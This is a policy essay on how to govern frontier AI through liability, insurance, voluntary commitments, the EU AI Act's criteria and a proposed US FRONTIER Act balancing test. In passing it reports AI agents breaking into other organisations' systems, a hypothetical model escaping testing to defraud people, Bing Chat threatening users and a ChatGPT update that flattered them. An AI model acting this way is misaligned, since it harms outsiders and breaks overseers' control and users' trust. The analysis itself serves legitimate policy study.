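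Whether liability or regulation works better depends partly on who has the necessary information. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which helps when the company understands the risk better than officials do. But it also relies on victims to notice the harm and trace its cause, so regulation has the advantage when that takes a state investigation. A regulator costs money every year, while lawsuits cost money only after somebody gets hurt. Lawsuits are expensive, however. Shavell cites estimates that getting a dollar to a victim costs at least another dollar in legal and other expenses.

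Most lawsuits also depend on negligence, meaning the company pays only if it took too little care. Courts look at how a company did something, and rarely at whether or how much it should have done it. Shavell includes research and development among the decisions that a negligence standard covers poorly. A jury could decide whether a developer tested a model properly, but would struggle to decide whether the developer should have trained the model at all.

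Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, while major hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), he found that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about risk and injurers too often avoid paying for the harm they cause.

### Malfunctions: the developer as the nearest cause

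Liability is most likely to work when a model malfunctions, because no criminal's actions come between the developer and the harm. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against relying on lawsuits to govern AI, but says few would dispute that OpenAI could face liability if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers.

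A developer knows much more about its model than any official does, and its customers can pressure it, as ChatGPT's users did when they complained about an update that made the chatbot flatter them. But the people an agent harms may not be customers, in which case they lack this influence.

Winning a case may be hard because American courts normally hold a careless company responsible only for harm that it could have foreseen, and nobody can predict exactly what a language model will do. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses asking instead whether the company could have foreseen failures of this general kind. If so, the company would have a duty to take care, but the court would still have to divide the blame among everyone involved. Anthropic's first three break-ins followed a misunderstanding with Irregular, so a court might have to consider the conduct of both companies as well as the model's.

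Customers face a further obstacle because, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes, software companies sell their products "as is" and disclaim all liability in contracts that customers cannot negotiate. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical goods decades ago, but software disclaimers survive. If an agent attacks a stranger's computer, the stranger has signed no such contract and may have a clearer claim. But victims have to know about an attack to bring a claim, and in 2026 several learned of theirs only because the developer told them, sometimes months later.

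Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether developers could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, that smaller start-ups probably could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from investors. This was in mid-2025, when investors valued OpenAI at about $300 billion and Anthropic at about $60 billion. A $1 billion claim would have been much easier for either company to meet.

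Inability to pay is therefore a weak reason to regulate the largest developers over a $1 billion accident, about the level at which SB 53 starts to treat damage as catastrophic. A better reason is the chance that nobody would sue. In an ordinary malfunction, such as a chatbot inventing a discount, the victim knows what happened and the company can afford to pay. The victim of an agent's intrusion may not know it happened, and a rule requiring developers to monitor their agents and report intrusions would correct that.

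### Malicious use: a criminal in between

A fraudster or hacker is the obvious person to sue, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Shavell lists criminal law among the remedies for injurers who cannot pay, because prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Prison deters them much less if they expect to escape punishment, as hackers protected by a foreign government often do.

Victims may then turn to the developer, who will blame the criminal. Lawyers call the criminal's decision a *novus actus interveniens*, a new act that breaks the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will use this defence when a user has jailbroken a model. It argues that the defence should succeed only if the jailbreak was sophisticated, because otherwise a company could benefit from its own weak safeguards.

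*Operational Agency* (2026) relies on an American rule that someone else's later act does not excuse a party that created the risk of that act. For example, a hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk cannot easily put all the blame on a burglar who uses them. Similarly, a malicious prompt may be the main legal cause of a harm, but a developer that negligently built an easily exploited tool may still share the liability. This argument is persuasive, but it gives developers little certainty about which safeguards a court would expect.

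Many liability cases would never reach court. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI found the flaw or wrote the malware.

Knowledge about misuse is also divided between developers and governments. A developer can read prompts and knows what its filters block. A government may know more about which groups are seeking a pathogen, and may have good reason to keep that secret. Lawsuits don't combine this knowledge before an attack, but a regulator with security clearance could.

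The damages from the worst attacks could also be too large for a company to pay. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, damages for an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would total $500 billion. By Trout's figures, all the property and casualty insurers in the United States together have about $1.1 trillion available to cover losses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much larger it might be.

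Administrative cost is another reason to place a duty on the developer. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. If the law acted only against the users, the police would have to respond to every case, while the developer might have little duty to prevent the next 10,000. A duty on the developer would cost the state less if the frauds depended on that developer's model, but voice-cloning frauds usually do not depend on any one developer's model.

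### Whether insurers could do the regulator's job

Insurers can act as private regulators. According to Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, they can monitor customers, charge careful ones less, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. Insurance also creates moral hazard, since a company that has passed on its losses has less reason to avoid them. Insurers reduce harm only if their oversight outweighs this effect.

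Existing insurance largely excludes catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for each claim. A few specialist insurers and several start-ups now compete to price AI risk, according to a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI by an employee of one of them. But insurance cannot replace liability, because companies have little reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. California's policy advisers received this warning in 2025, when the Institute for Law & AI published comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

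Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer even with strict liability, because of what happened in cyber insurance. Victims kept attacks quiet, so insurers lacked data. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires and set most prices by revenue or industry, so companies gained little by improving their security. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. The lawyers whom insurers sent to oversee investigations sometimes preferred to have no record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it came up in court.

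Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive about the same industry, crediting nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Both accounts could be right, because multi-factor authentication was a simple precaution that security experts already understood, and there is no equivalent for an agent that reasons its way past its instructions.

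Trout proposes requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they would own jointly. This would give them reason to watch one another. Because the insurance would be compulsory, the proposal is more an argument about what form compulsion should take than an alternative to it.

Stricter liability also has drawbacks. Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance, so wider liability would make consumers pay twice for much of the same cover. The Noema essay argues for punitive damages, which exceed the harm done. After a small accident, a court could use them to charge a company for the much larger one it had risked, and the 2026 break-ins would be suitable cases. But the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and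 experts have so far been unable to do this convincingly for loss of control.

### The European Union's criteria

The EU AI Act sets out factors for a similar decision. It places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which an annex lists by area, such as recruitment and education. *Article 7* lets the European Commission add a use within those areas if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. These provisions start to apply in December 2027.

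Article 7 governs uses, not models, and the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A model that can do thousands of things has no single intended purpose to assess. Most of the criteria are still useful questions to ask about a frontier model:

| Criterion in Article 7 | How it might apply to a frontier model |
|---|---|
| How severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect | Very high for an epidemic; low per victim but widespread for fraud |
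| Whether harm has occurred or caused documented concern | Yes for cybercrime and agents' break-ins; mainly concern for biological weapons |
| How far the system acts alone, and whether a person can override it | A growing problem with agents |
| Whether people depend on the result and cannot opt out | True of a patient, and of a stranger whose network an agent attacks |
| Whether anyone can easily reverse the outcome | No, once users have downloaded a dangerous open-weight model |
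| How large and likely the benefits are | Large, and spread over many uses |
| Whether existing law prevents the harm or provides redress | Better for ordinary fraud than for an agent inside a developer's own systems |

Under the reversibility criterion, the Commission may never treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Under Article 7, the Commission must also disregard claims for damages when it considers whether existing EU law offers effective redress, so the possibility of suing for damages does not count against a new rule. Shavell, by contrast, would begin by asking whether lawsuits would be enough.

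The criteria have no weights, so two officials could apply them honestly and disagree. Officials also compare each new use with those already on the list, so the original selection sets the standard. Even so, the criteria make it harder to base a decision on severity alone.

### Why voluntary promises may not last

If developers reliably kept strong promises, regulators could do without a compulsory rule. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased model weights. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits they set themselves.

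Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. Many companies did publish frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released embarrassing incident reports that no law required. But reporting has been inconsistent, and Anthropic's first risk report left out its contractor platforms. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is even harder to check, because the developer may be the only one who knows it has such a model.

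Competition weakens promises most when keeping them would put a developer at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers would each like to spend two extra months on testing. If only one does, it may lose customers and investors to the other, so both have a reason to skip the extra tests. The clause in OpenAI's framework about relaxing safeguards after a rival's release is a response to this pressure.

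A related problem is that safety research has high initial costs and competitors share in the benefits, as Trout observes. Lawsuits do little about this because they make a company pay for the harm it does but don't reward it for discoveries that help everyone. Even a strong supporter of AI liability concedes this in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. A disaster at one careless company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, but that company would bear only part of the loss.

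Agreements between companies can help, although Ball warns that fear of antitrust investigations discourages competitors from sharing information directly. A law can require all of them to test, so that no company falls behind the others by testing. They could still fall behind competitors in countries where the law does not apply.

### Developers who ask for rules

AI companies' enthusiasm for regulation has varied. In March 2025, Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the leading companies had gone from begging for regulation to talking confidently about growth and beating China. Eighteen months later, OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote that AI's growing role in developing new AI "demands more than voluntary commitments".

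Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also wanted developers to be required to tell affected organisations promptly when a model gets past their security and reaches protected systems. These duties would apply only to the few laboratories with the most capable models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that the company supported compulsory outside reviews. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

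On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate asking for the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories of the letter, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), included groups as different as Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute. They also wrote that advanced AI clearly presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The evidence for that is weaker than they suggest, since METR's best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment at Anthropic had been low in July. There is much better evidence for their complaint that outsiders cannot tell whether companies keep their own safety commitments.

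When a large company asks for regulation, critics suspect it of wanting to burden its competitors, since it can afford auditors and compliance staff that smaller rivals cannot. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, remarks that such a company usually wants a particular kind of regulation. A mild law may also prevent a strict one. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) described Lehane's state campaign as an effort to pass safety laws "that the industry can live with". The timing also invites suspicion, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Shah (2026) noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

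Predictable rules could also appeal to developers by reducing their risk of lawsuits. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that companies that meet an official safety standard should in some cases be exempt from all liability, because fear of litigation can discourage valuable innovation.

Some facts count against the cynical reading. Lehane would exempt start-ups, although this would do little for a company trying to reach the frontier. Ball thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate and public critic of OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support for compulsory audits in Illinois. A request for regulation can be right even if it is self-interested, so regulators would do better to examine who writes the standard than why a company wants it. The coalition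 insists that the government write it, while OpenAI wants to develop industry standards alongside federal law.

### The case for resilience and existing law

The most developed argument against special rules for models comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, with people and institutions largely in control. Narayanan, in slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold gradually over decades. For catastrophic risk, he and Kapoor recommend relying mainly on resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source.

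Resilience has an advantage over controlling models. A patched computer resists criminals whether they use Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all, while a safeguard on Claude stops only the first group. The NCSC found that ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures meant to control superintelligent AI could make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would also keep them from many of the people who defend networks.

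Existing law provides another argument against a compulsory rule. Fraud, hacking and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and negligent companies already owe damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer describe the standard view among economists of law that governments would seldom need to regulate if courts enforced contracts and decided injury claims. Courts can adapt as harms appear, whereas legislators have to guess what those harms will be. Ball also expects professions threatened by AI, including doctors, lawyers and teachers, to lobby a new AI regulator for rules that protect their jobs.

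Regulating uses can, however, impose a heavier burden than regulating models. A rule about models applies to a handful of developers, while a rule requiring risk assessments for every use could apply to employers and hospitals across the economy. Ball criticises use-based laws for this reason, and prefers to enforce existing law after harm occurs while expecting developers to prevent major harms.

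The case for relying on resilience and existing law is strongest for everyday misuse. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and police can pursue people who make sexual deepfakes, most of whom don't need a frontier model. The case also applies to much of today's cybercrime and to the sepsis and beach-water tools, which their buyers could have tested. It becomes less convincing for cyberattacks as models start to defeat hardened networks, because a small hospital cannot improve its defences as fast as a developer can release a new model.

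Regulating the use and sale of AI works poorly when a developer's own agents cause the harm. In the Hugging Face break-in, there was no customer's use for the law to restrict, and OpenAI had not put the agents' test environment on sale. Only OpenAI could have contained the agents. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that their account of human control also leaves out superintelligent AI, an idea they consider incoherent as usually described. Their argument offers little reassurance to readers who think that agents might permanently escape control.

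Biological attack is the clearest case for both protecting AI models and building resilience. Screening synthetic DNA orders builds resilience and works whichever model the attacker used. But nobody can undo an epidemic or pay for its damage afterwards, and the experts who expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk assumed that models would be protected as well as DNA orders screened.

A compulsory duty to report incidents is easier to justify than compulsory safeguards, because even sceptics of such safeguards need the information. Narayanan and Kapoor treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's reporting rules because cyber insurers went more than two decades without good data, which companies withheld to protect their reputations.

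## Weighing benefits, costs and uncertainty

A compulsory rule may cost more than the reduction in risk is worth, even if nothing else would reduce that risk. The regulator also has to choose between deciding now and waiting for better evidence, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that is useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm it could have prevented.

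The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that after a sudden leap in capabilities it might be too late to reduce the risk at all. It also described two kinds of measure that may ease the dilemma. The first brings in safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and the second requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, because the first kind lets a dangerous model go on sale if tests missed the danger, while the second may hold back a harmless model, perhaps for a long time, since nobody has a settled method for showing that a powerful model will stay under control.

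The risk of irreversible harm also favours acting early, because a legislature can repeal a wasteful law but nobody can recall an open-weight model or reverse an epidemic. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because laws are hard to repeal in practice. Auditors who earn their living from a rule, and staff hired to comply with it, have a reason to keep it.

### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

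American federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their major regulations. For a rule about AI, the benefits are the harms it prevents. The costs include compliance and any good that the rule stops AI from doing.

To compare benefits with costs, agencies put a money value on saving lives. The US Department of Transportation uses about $13 million per life. The figure comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, or the extra wages they will accept for a small increase. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

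Other effects are harder to price. A White House (2023) report aimed to identify common effects that agencies still struggle to quantify, and it treated who gains and who loses as a subject for further work. For AI, the effects that are hard to price include a two-year delay in a scientific discovery and the theft of a country's identity records.

Courts can also strike down a rule if the numbers behind it are weak. Cecot (2023) recounts how the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos under a law that required it to consider benefits and costs and choose the "least burdensome" approach. The agency did a cost-benefit analysis, but an appeals court struck down the ban. The evidence that asbestos kills people was far better than any evidence about frontier models, so an AI regulator under a similar law would be in a weaker position.

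The main alternative is the precautionary principle. Under its mild form, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to this version, but it leaves most of the decision open. Under its strong form, nobody may go ahead with a risky activity until they have shown that it is safe.

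The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks of their own. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of a disease the drug could have treated. Taken literally, the principle forbids both selling the drug and banning it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice one set of risks and overlook the other. A rule that delays a frontier model may likewise delay a vaccine or a security fix that the model would have helped develop.

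Sunstein would still guard against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability, as long as doing so does not cost too much or create comparable dangers. Loss of control meets the first condition, since experts have no reliable probability for it. A duty to report incidents surely meets the second, but a long halt to training might not.

### A rule that costs $100 million

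In an invented example, a rule costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly risk of a disaster by 0.4 percentage points, half of the risk the model added in the earlier worked example. The rule would save an average of $4 million a year if the disaster would cost $1 billion (0.004 × $1 billion), and $4 billion a year if it would cost $1 trillion.

| Assumed loss | Average yearly saving | Saving after the rule's cost |
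|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $4 million | −$96 million |
| $25 billion | $100 million | 0 |
| $130 billion (10,000 deaths at $13 million each) | $520 million | $420 million |
| $1 trillion | $4 billion | $3.9 billion |

Whether the rule is worth its cost depends more on the assumed size of the worst case than on the risk estimate, even if that estimate is off by a factor of ten. The rule would cost more than it saved against a $1 billion disaster even if it removed ten times as much risk as expected. Against a $1 trillion disaster, its benefits would be four times its cost even if it removed only a tenth as much. SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic property damage at $1 billion, so the smallest catastrophe in the statute could not by itself justify a rule this expensive.

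The rule can pass even if the regulator thinks the larger figure is very unlikely. Suppose the regulator gives a 97 percent chance that the disaster would cost $1 billion and a 3 percent chance that it would cost $1 trillion. The average loss is then about $31 billion, so the rule saves an average of $124 million a year and passes. Almost all of that saving comes from the 3 percent chance of a $1 trillion loss.

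This makes the method easy to abuse. If the assumed loss is $1,000 trillion, the same rule would pay for itself by lowering the probability of that loss by one in ten million, and no study could confirm or refute a number that small. Opponents can abuse the method in the same way by assuming that the rule would delay a cure for cancer. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them against.

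Regulators can use break-even analysis to work out how large a rule's benefits would have to be to justify its costs, without claiming to know how large they are. RAND, a research organisation, applied it to a proposed American rule on travel documents at land borders because the data on terrorism were too poor for a full comparison of benefits and costs. In the example, the rule breaks even at a loss of $25 billion. If the loss is $1 billion, the rule would have to remove ten percentage points of risk to break even, and if the loss is $1 trillion, a hundredth of a percentage point is enough.

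The regulator can then compare the break-even point with real events. The NotPetya attack of 2017, often described as the most destructive cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage. To justify the rule by cyber risk alone, the regulator would need to expect a much worse attack or show that the rule would also prevent many smaller ones. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $1.3 trillion at the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, far above the break-even point. The dispute would then be about whether the rule removed the 0.4 points, which trials and tests can help to answer.

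### The FRONTIER Act's balancing test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would write this kind of balancing into law. It defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, wants rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

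Private companies or nonprofits, licensed by the Department of Commerce as independent verification organisations, would apply the test. Each very large developer would have to hire one to assess its safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. A developer is very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that there are about five such companies. The verifier would report to the company and the government at least every six months, and recommend changes if the mitigation was inadequate.

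The test compares the wrong things, though it has two merits. It takes account of a model's benefits, whereas a limit like the one for British nuclear plants ignores what the plant produces. A model that speeds up medical research may be worth more risk than one that writes advertisements. The test also doesn't require developers to show zero risk, which none of them could do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and creates an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion a year. It would pass the FRONTIER test even if the developer had refused to install a $10 million filter that would halve the risk and save $5 billion a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favor the filter, because it compares each precaution's benefits with its own cost. The FRONTIER test looks at the model as a whole, so a model with large benefits can pass without cheap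 precautions. The verifier recommends the changes "necessary to achieve" acceptable mitigation, and the filter isn't necessary because this model's mitigation is already acceptable under the test.

The developer of a model worth $1 billion a year with an expected loss of $2 billion would have to cut that loss by more than half to pass, whatever the cost. Rejecting such a model may be right, but the contrast means the most profitable and widely used models could face the loosest standard. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and could use them to close this gap. A simpler remedy would be to add a second condition to the statute, requiring developers to adopt any further safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents.

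The bill also measures benefits and risks against different baselines. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find elsewhere without a foundation model, but the bill has no matching exclusion for benefits. If last year's model already gives doctors nearly everything the new one does, the new model's developer could still claim the whole benefit. A verifier could insist on counting only what the new model adds, but the definition does not require it.

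It also matters who receives the benefits. Suppose the $50 billion consists of $250 for each of 200 million subscribers, while the $10 billion risk falls on everybody. Cost-benefit analysis records a gain of $40 billion, on the theory that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nothing obliges them to do so. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An epidemic would also affect countries where few people had a subscription.

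Medicine regulators weigh benefits against risks too, but the patient who might suffer the side effects is usually also the one who might recover, and can refuse the drug. Frontier models, like a factory that pollutes a river, can harm people who are not their customers. The problem is worse for a model that only the developer's own staff use, because outsiders share the risk from the start and receive any benefit later. The U.S. House of Representatives bill applies the assessment duty to internal use, but it does not settle whether verifiers should give extra weight to people who never agreed to the risk, or whether they should count foreigners at all.

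Under the bill, a company that the developer selects and pays answers these questions first. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this arrangement and expects competition to reward verifiers with a good reputation. Developers would avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive, and presumably strict ones too. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate mitigation. But the bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Unlike the technical job of checking code and security, deciding how many expected deaths a useful product may cause is a political job, and a licensed engineering firm has no particular authority to do it.

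The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the balancing test as the benchmark for verifiers. The test does not govern the bill's strongest power, an emergency order to suspend a model, which requires only a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the model's benefits. That is defensible because nobody has time to add up the benefits in an emergency, and the order can restrict particular uses and leave valuable ones alone. A model could also fail the balancing test for years without posing an imminent risk. The bill would fine a developer for refusing an assessment but sets no fine for failing one, although Commerce could make corrective action compulsory by regulation.

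### What compliance costs

The best-known dispute about the cost of AI rules is over the EU's AI Act. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, meet the requirements. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, and a business using the system might spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

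The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, came to very different conclusions that summer. It predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. A small or medium-sized business with a high-risk system could have to spend up to €400,000, mostly to set up a quality management system, which is the documented procedures for controlling how a company designs and checks its products.

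Researchers at CEPS, a think tank that had helped to produce the Commission's figures, replied that the critics had treated an upper limit as the normal case. Many companies already have a quality management system, and most AI systems would not count as high-risk. Both sides used much the same study but disagreed mainly about what companies would do without the law, which is the baseline problem again, now applied to costs. Neither forecast has been properly tested, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and later.

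These figures are of little use for estimating frontier developers' costs, because their products cost far more than €170,000. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Published estimates of what safety duties cost such companies are scarce, but the FRONTIER Act's thresholds allow a rough comparison with their spending. A very large developer spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI, averaged over three years, so a $100 million bill would be at most about 3 percent of its average annual spending. For a company that just qualifies for the middle tier by spending $1 billion over three years, the same bill would be about 30 percent.

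This is why the bill has tiers. Middle-tier developers need an auditor to confirm that they follow their own framework, but only top-tier developers need a verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. King compares the lighter check to a professor glancing at an essay to see that it is complete and on topic, which takes far less time than judging its argument. Small companies that build products on another company's model fall outside the bill, though the model's developer may pass some of its costs on to them.

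California dealt with cost mostly by making its rule cheaper for developers. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes the resulting bill as "very light-touch". Four months before the state passed SB 53, the committee called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" but said their consequences could be catastrophic or even existential.

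Some of these savings leave the state with less information. Another concession, which requires companies to report certain incidents only if they cause harm, spares them some paperwork but hides near misses that would help a regulator judge whether worse incidents are coming. Under the FRONTIER bill, by contrast, companies would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

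A rule that is cheap to comply with may also have small benefits. If the large developers already do most of what a law requires, compliance costs them little, but the law also changes little in the short run. Its value is then in keeping those developers from dropping the practices later and in getting other companies to adopt them.

### Harm that a rule can cause

Compliance may be the smaller part of a rule's cost. If a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year, a rule that delays it by a week costs society nearly $1 billion, almost ten times the compliance bill in the invented example. With that delay included, the rule would break even at a loss of about $265 billion instead of $25 billion. A regulator who counts only auditors and paperwork could therefore approve a rule that does more harm than good. But the delay also allows another week to find dangerous flaws, and a catastrophe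 might lead governments to delay AI for much longer.

The effects of delaying a model's release are hardest to judge in computer security. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they consider it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. A safeguard that stops a model from looking for software flaws blocks both a criminal and a hospital's security team. If the criminal can use an open-weight model instead, the safeguard hurts only the hospital. But if the restricted model is much better than any alternative, delaying its general release for a few weeks while trusted defenders use it to fix their software could favour the defence. A rule that gives defenders early access would therefore do less damage than one that only sets a waiting period.

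Fixed costs also favour large companies, so critics are suspicious when those companies ask for rules. If the cost of assessments discourages challengers, the remaining developers can charge more, and dependence on a few models grows. However, a company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford a safety report. So far, the price of chips and data centres has done much more than any safety law to concentrate frontier development in a few companies.

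Critics also predict that developers will move abroad. Members of Congress who opposed California's earlier bill, SB 1047, warned of unintended consequences for American competitiveness. But developers could not escape most of these rules just by relocating. The FRONTIER bill covers any developer that operates in American interstate or foreign commerce, and the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. The more realistic dangers are that a company withholds a product from a market with strict rules, or that customers switch to foreign open-weight models whose developers ignore those rules. In both cases the country loses some of the benefit while still facing much of the risk.

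When several states regulate the same thing, they can add costs without adding safety. King argues that a national law would save developers from sending similar reports to many states or satisfying contradictory requirements. How serious this problem is depends on how much the state laws differ, since sending the same report to three states costs little more than sending it to one.

Opponents of a rule often want proof that AI causes catastrophes, but they accept forecasts that the rule will reduce innovation and drive companies away on much weaker evidence. A regulator that requires documented harm before counting a risk from AI should require the same before counting a risk from regulation.

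### How much evidence to demand

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy became common in 2024. Governor Newsom made this argument in his veto of SB 1047, and some Democrats in Congress told him that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing regulation until researchers understood AI's marginal risks. Seventeen academics took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted "highly committal" policies, and proposed research on how much risk AI adds.

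Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high bar for evidence can prevent people from getting the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without ever publishing a report on it. Researchers also study what they can measure easily, which excludes many of AI's effects on society. A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers less attentive to warnings.

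Casper and colleagues also compare the calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the seventeen academics had company ties that the article did not disclose.

The tobacco comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence. In 2024 the evidence for AI catastrophes was thin, and people with no financial interest said so. A conflict of interest is a good reason to read an argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. The ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and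 the prediction prompted them to look for it.

In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But ignorance strengthens the case for a process rule, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making companies register models, assess risks and report incidents.

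They list 15 such measures. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. One measure would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. This is meant to correct a perverse incentive, since lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later show to a jury. Companies could no longer protect themselves this way if the law required the documents.

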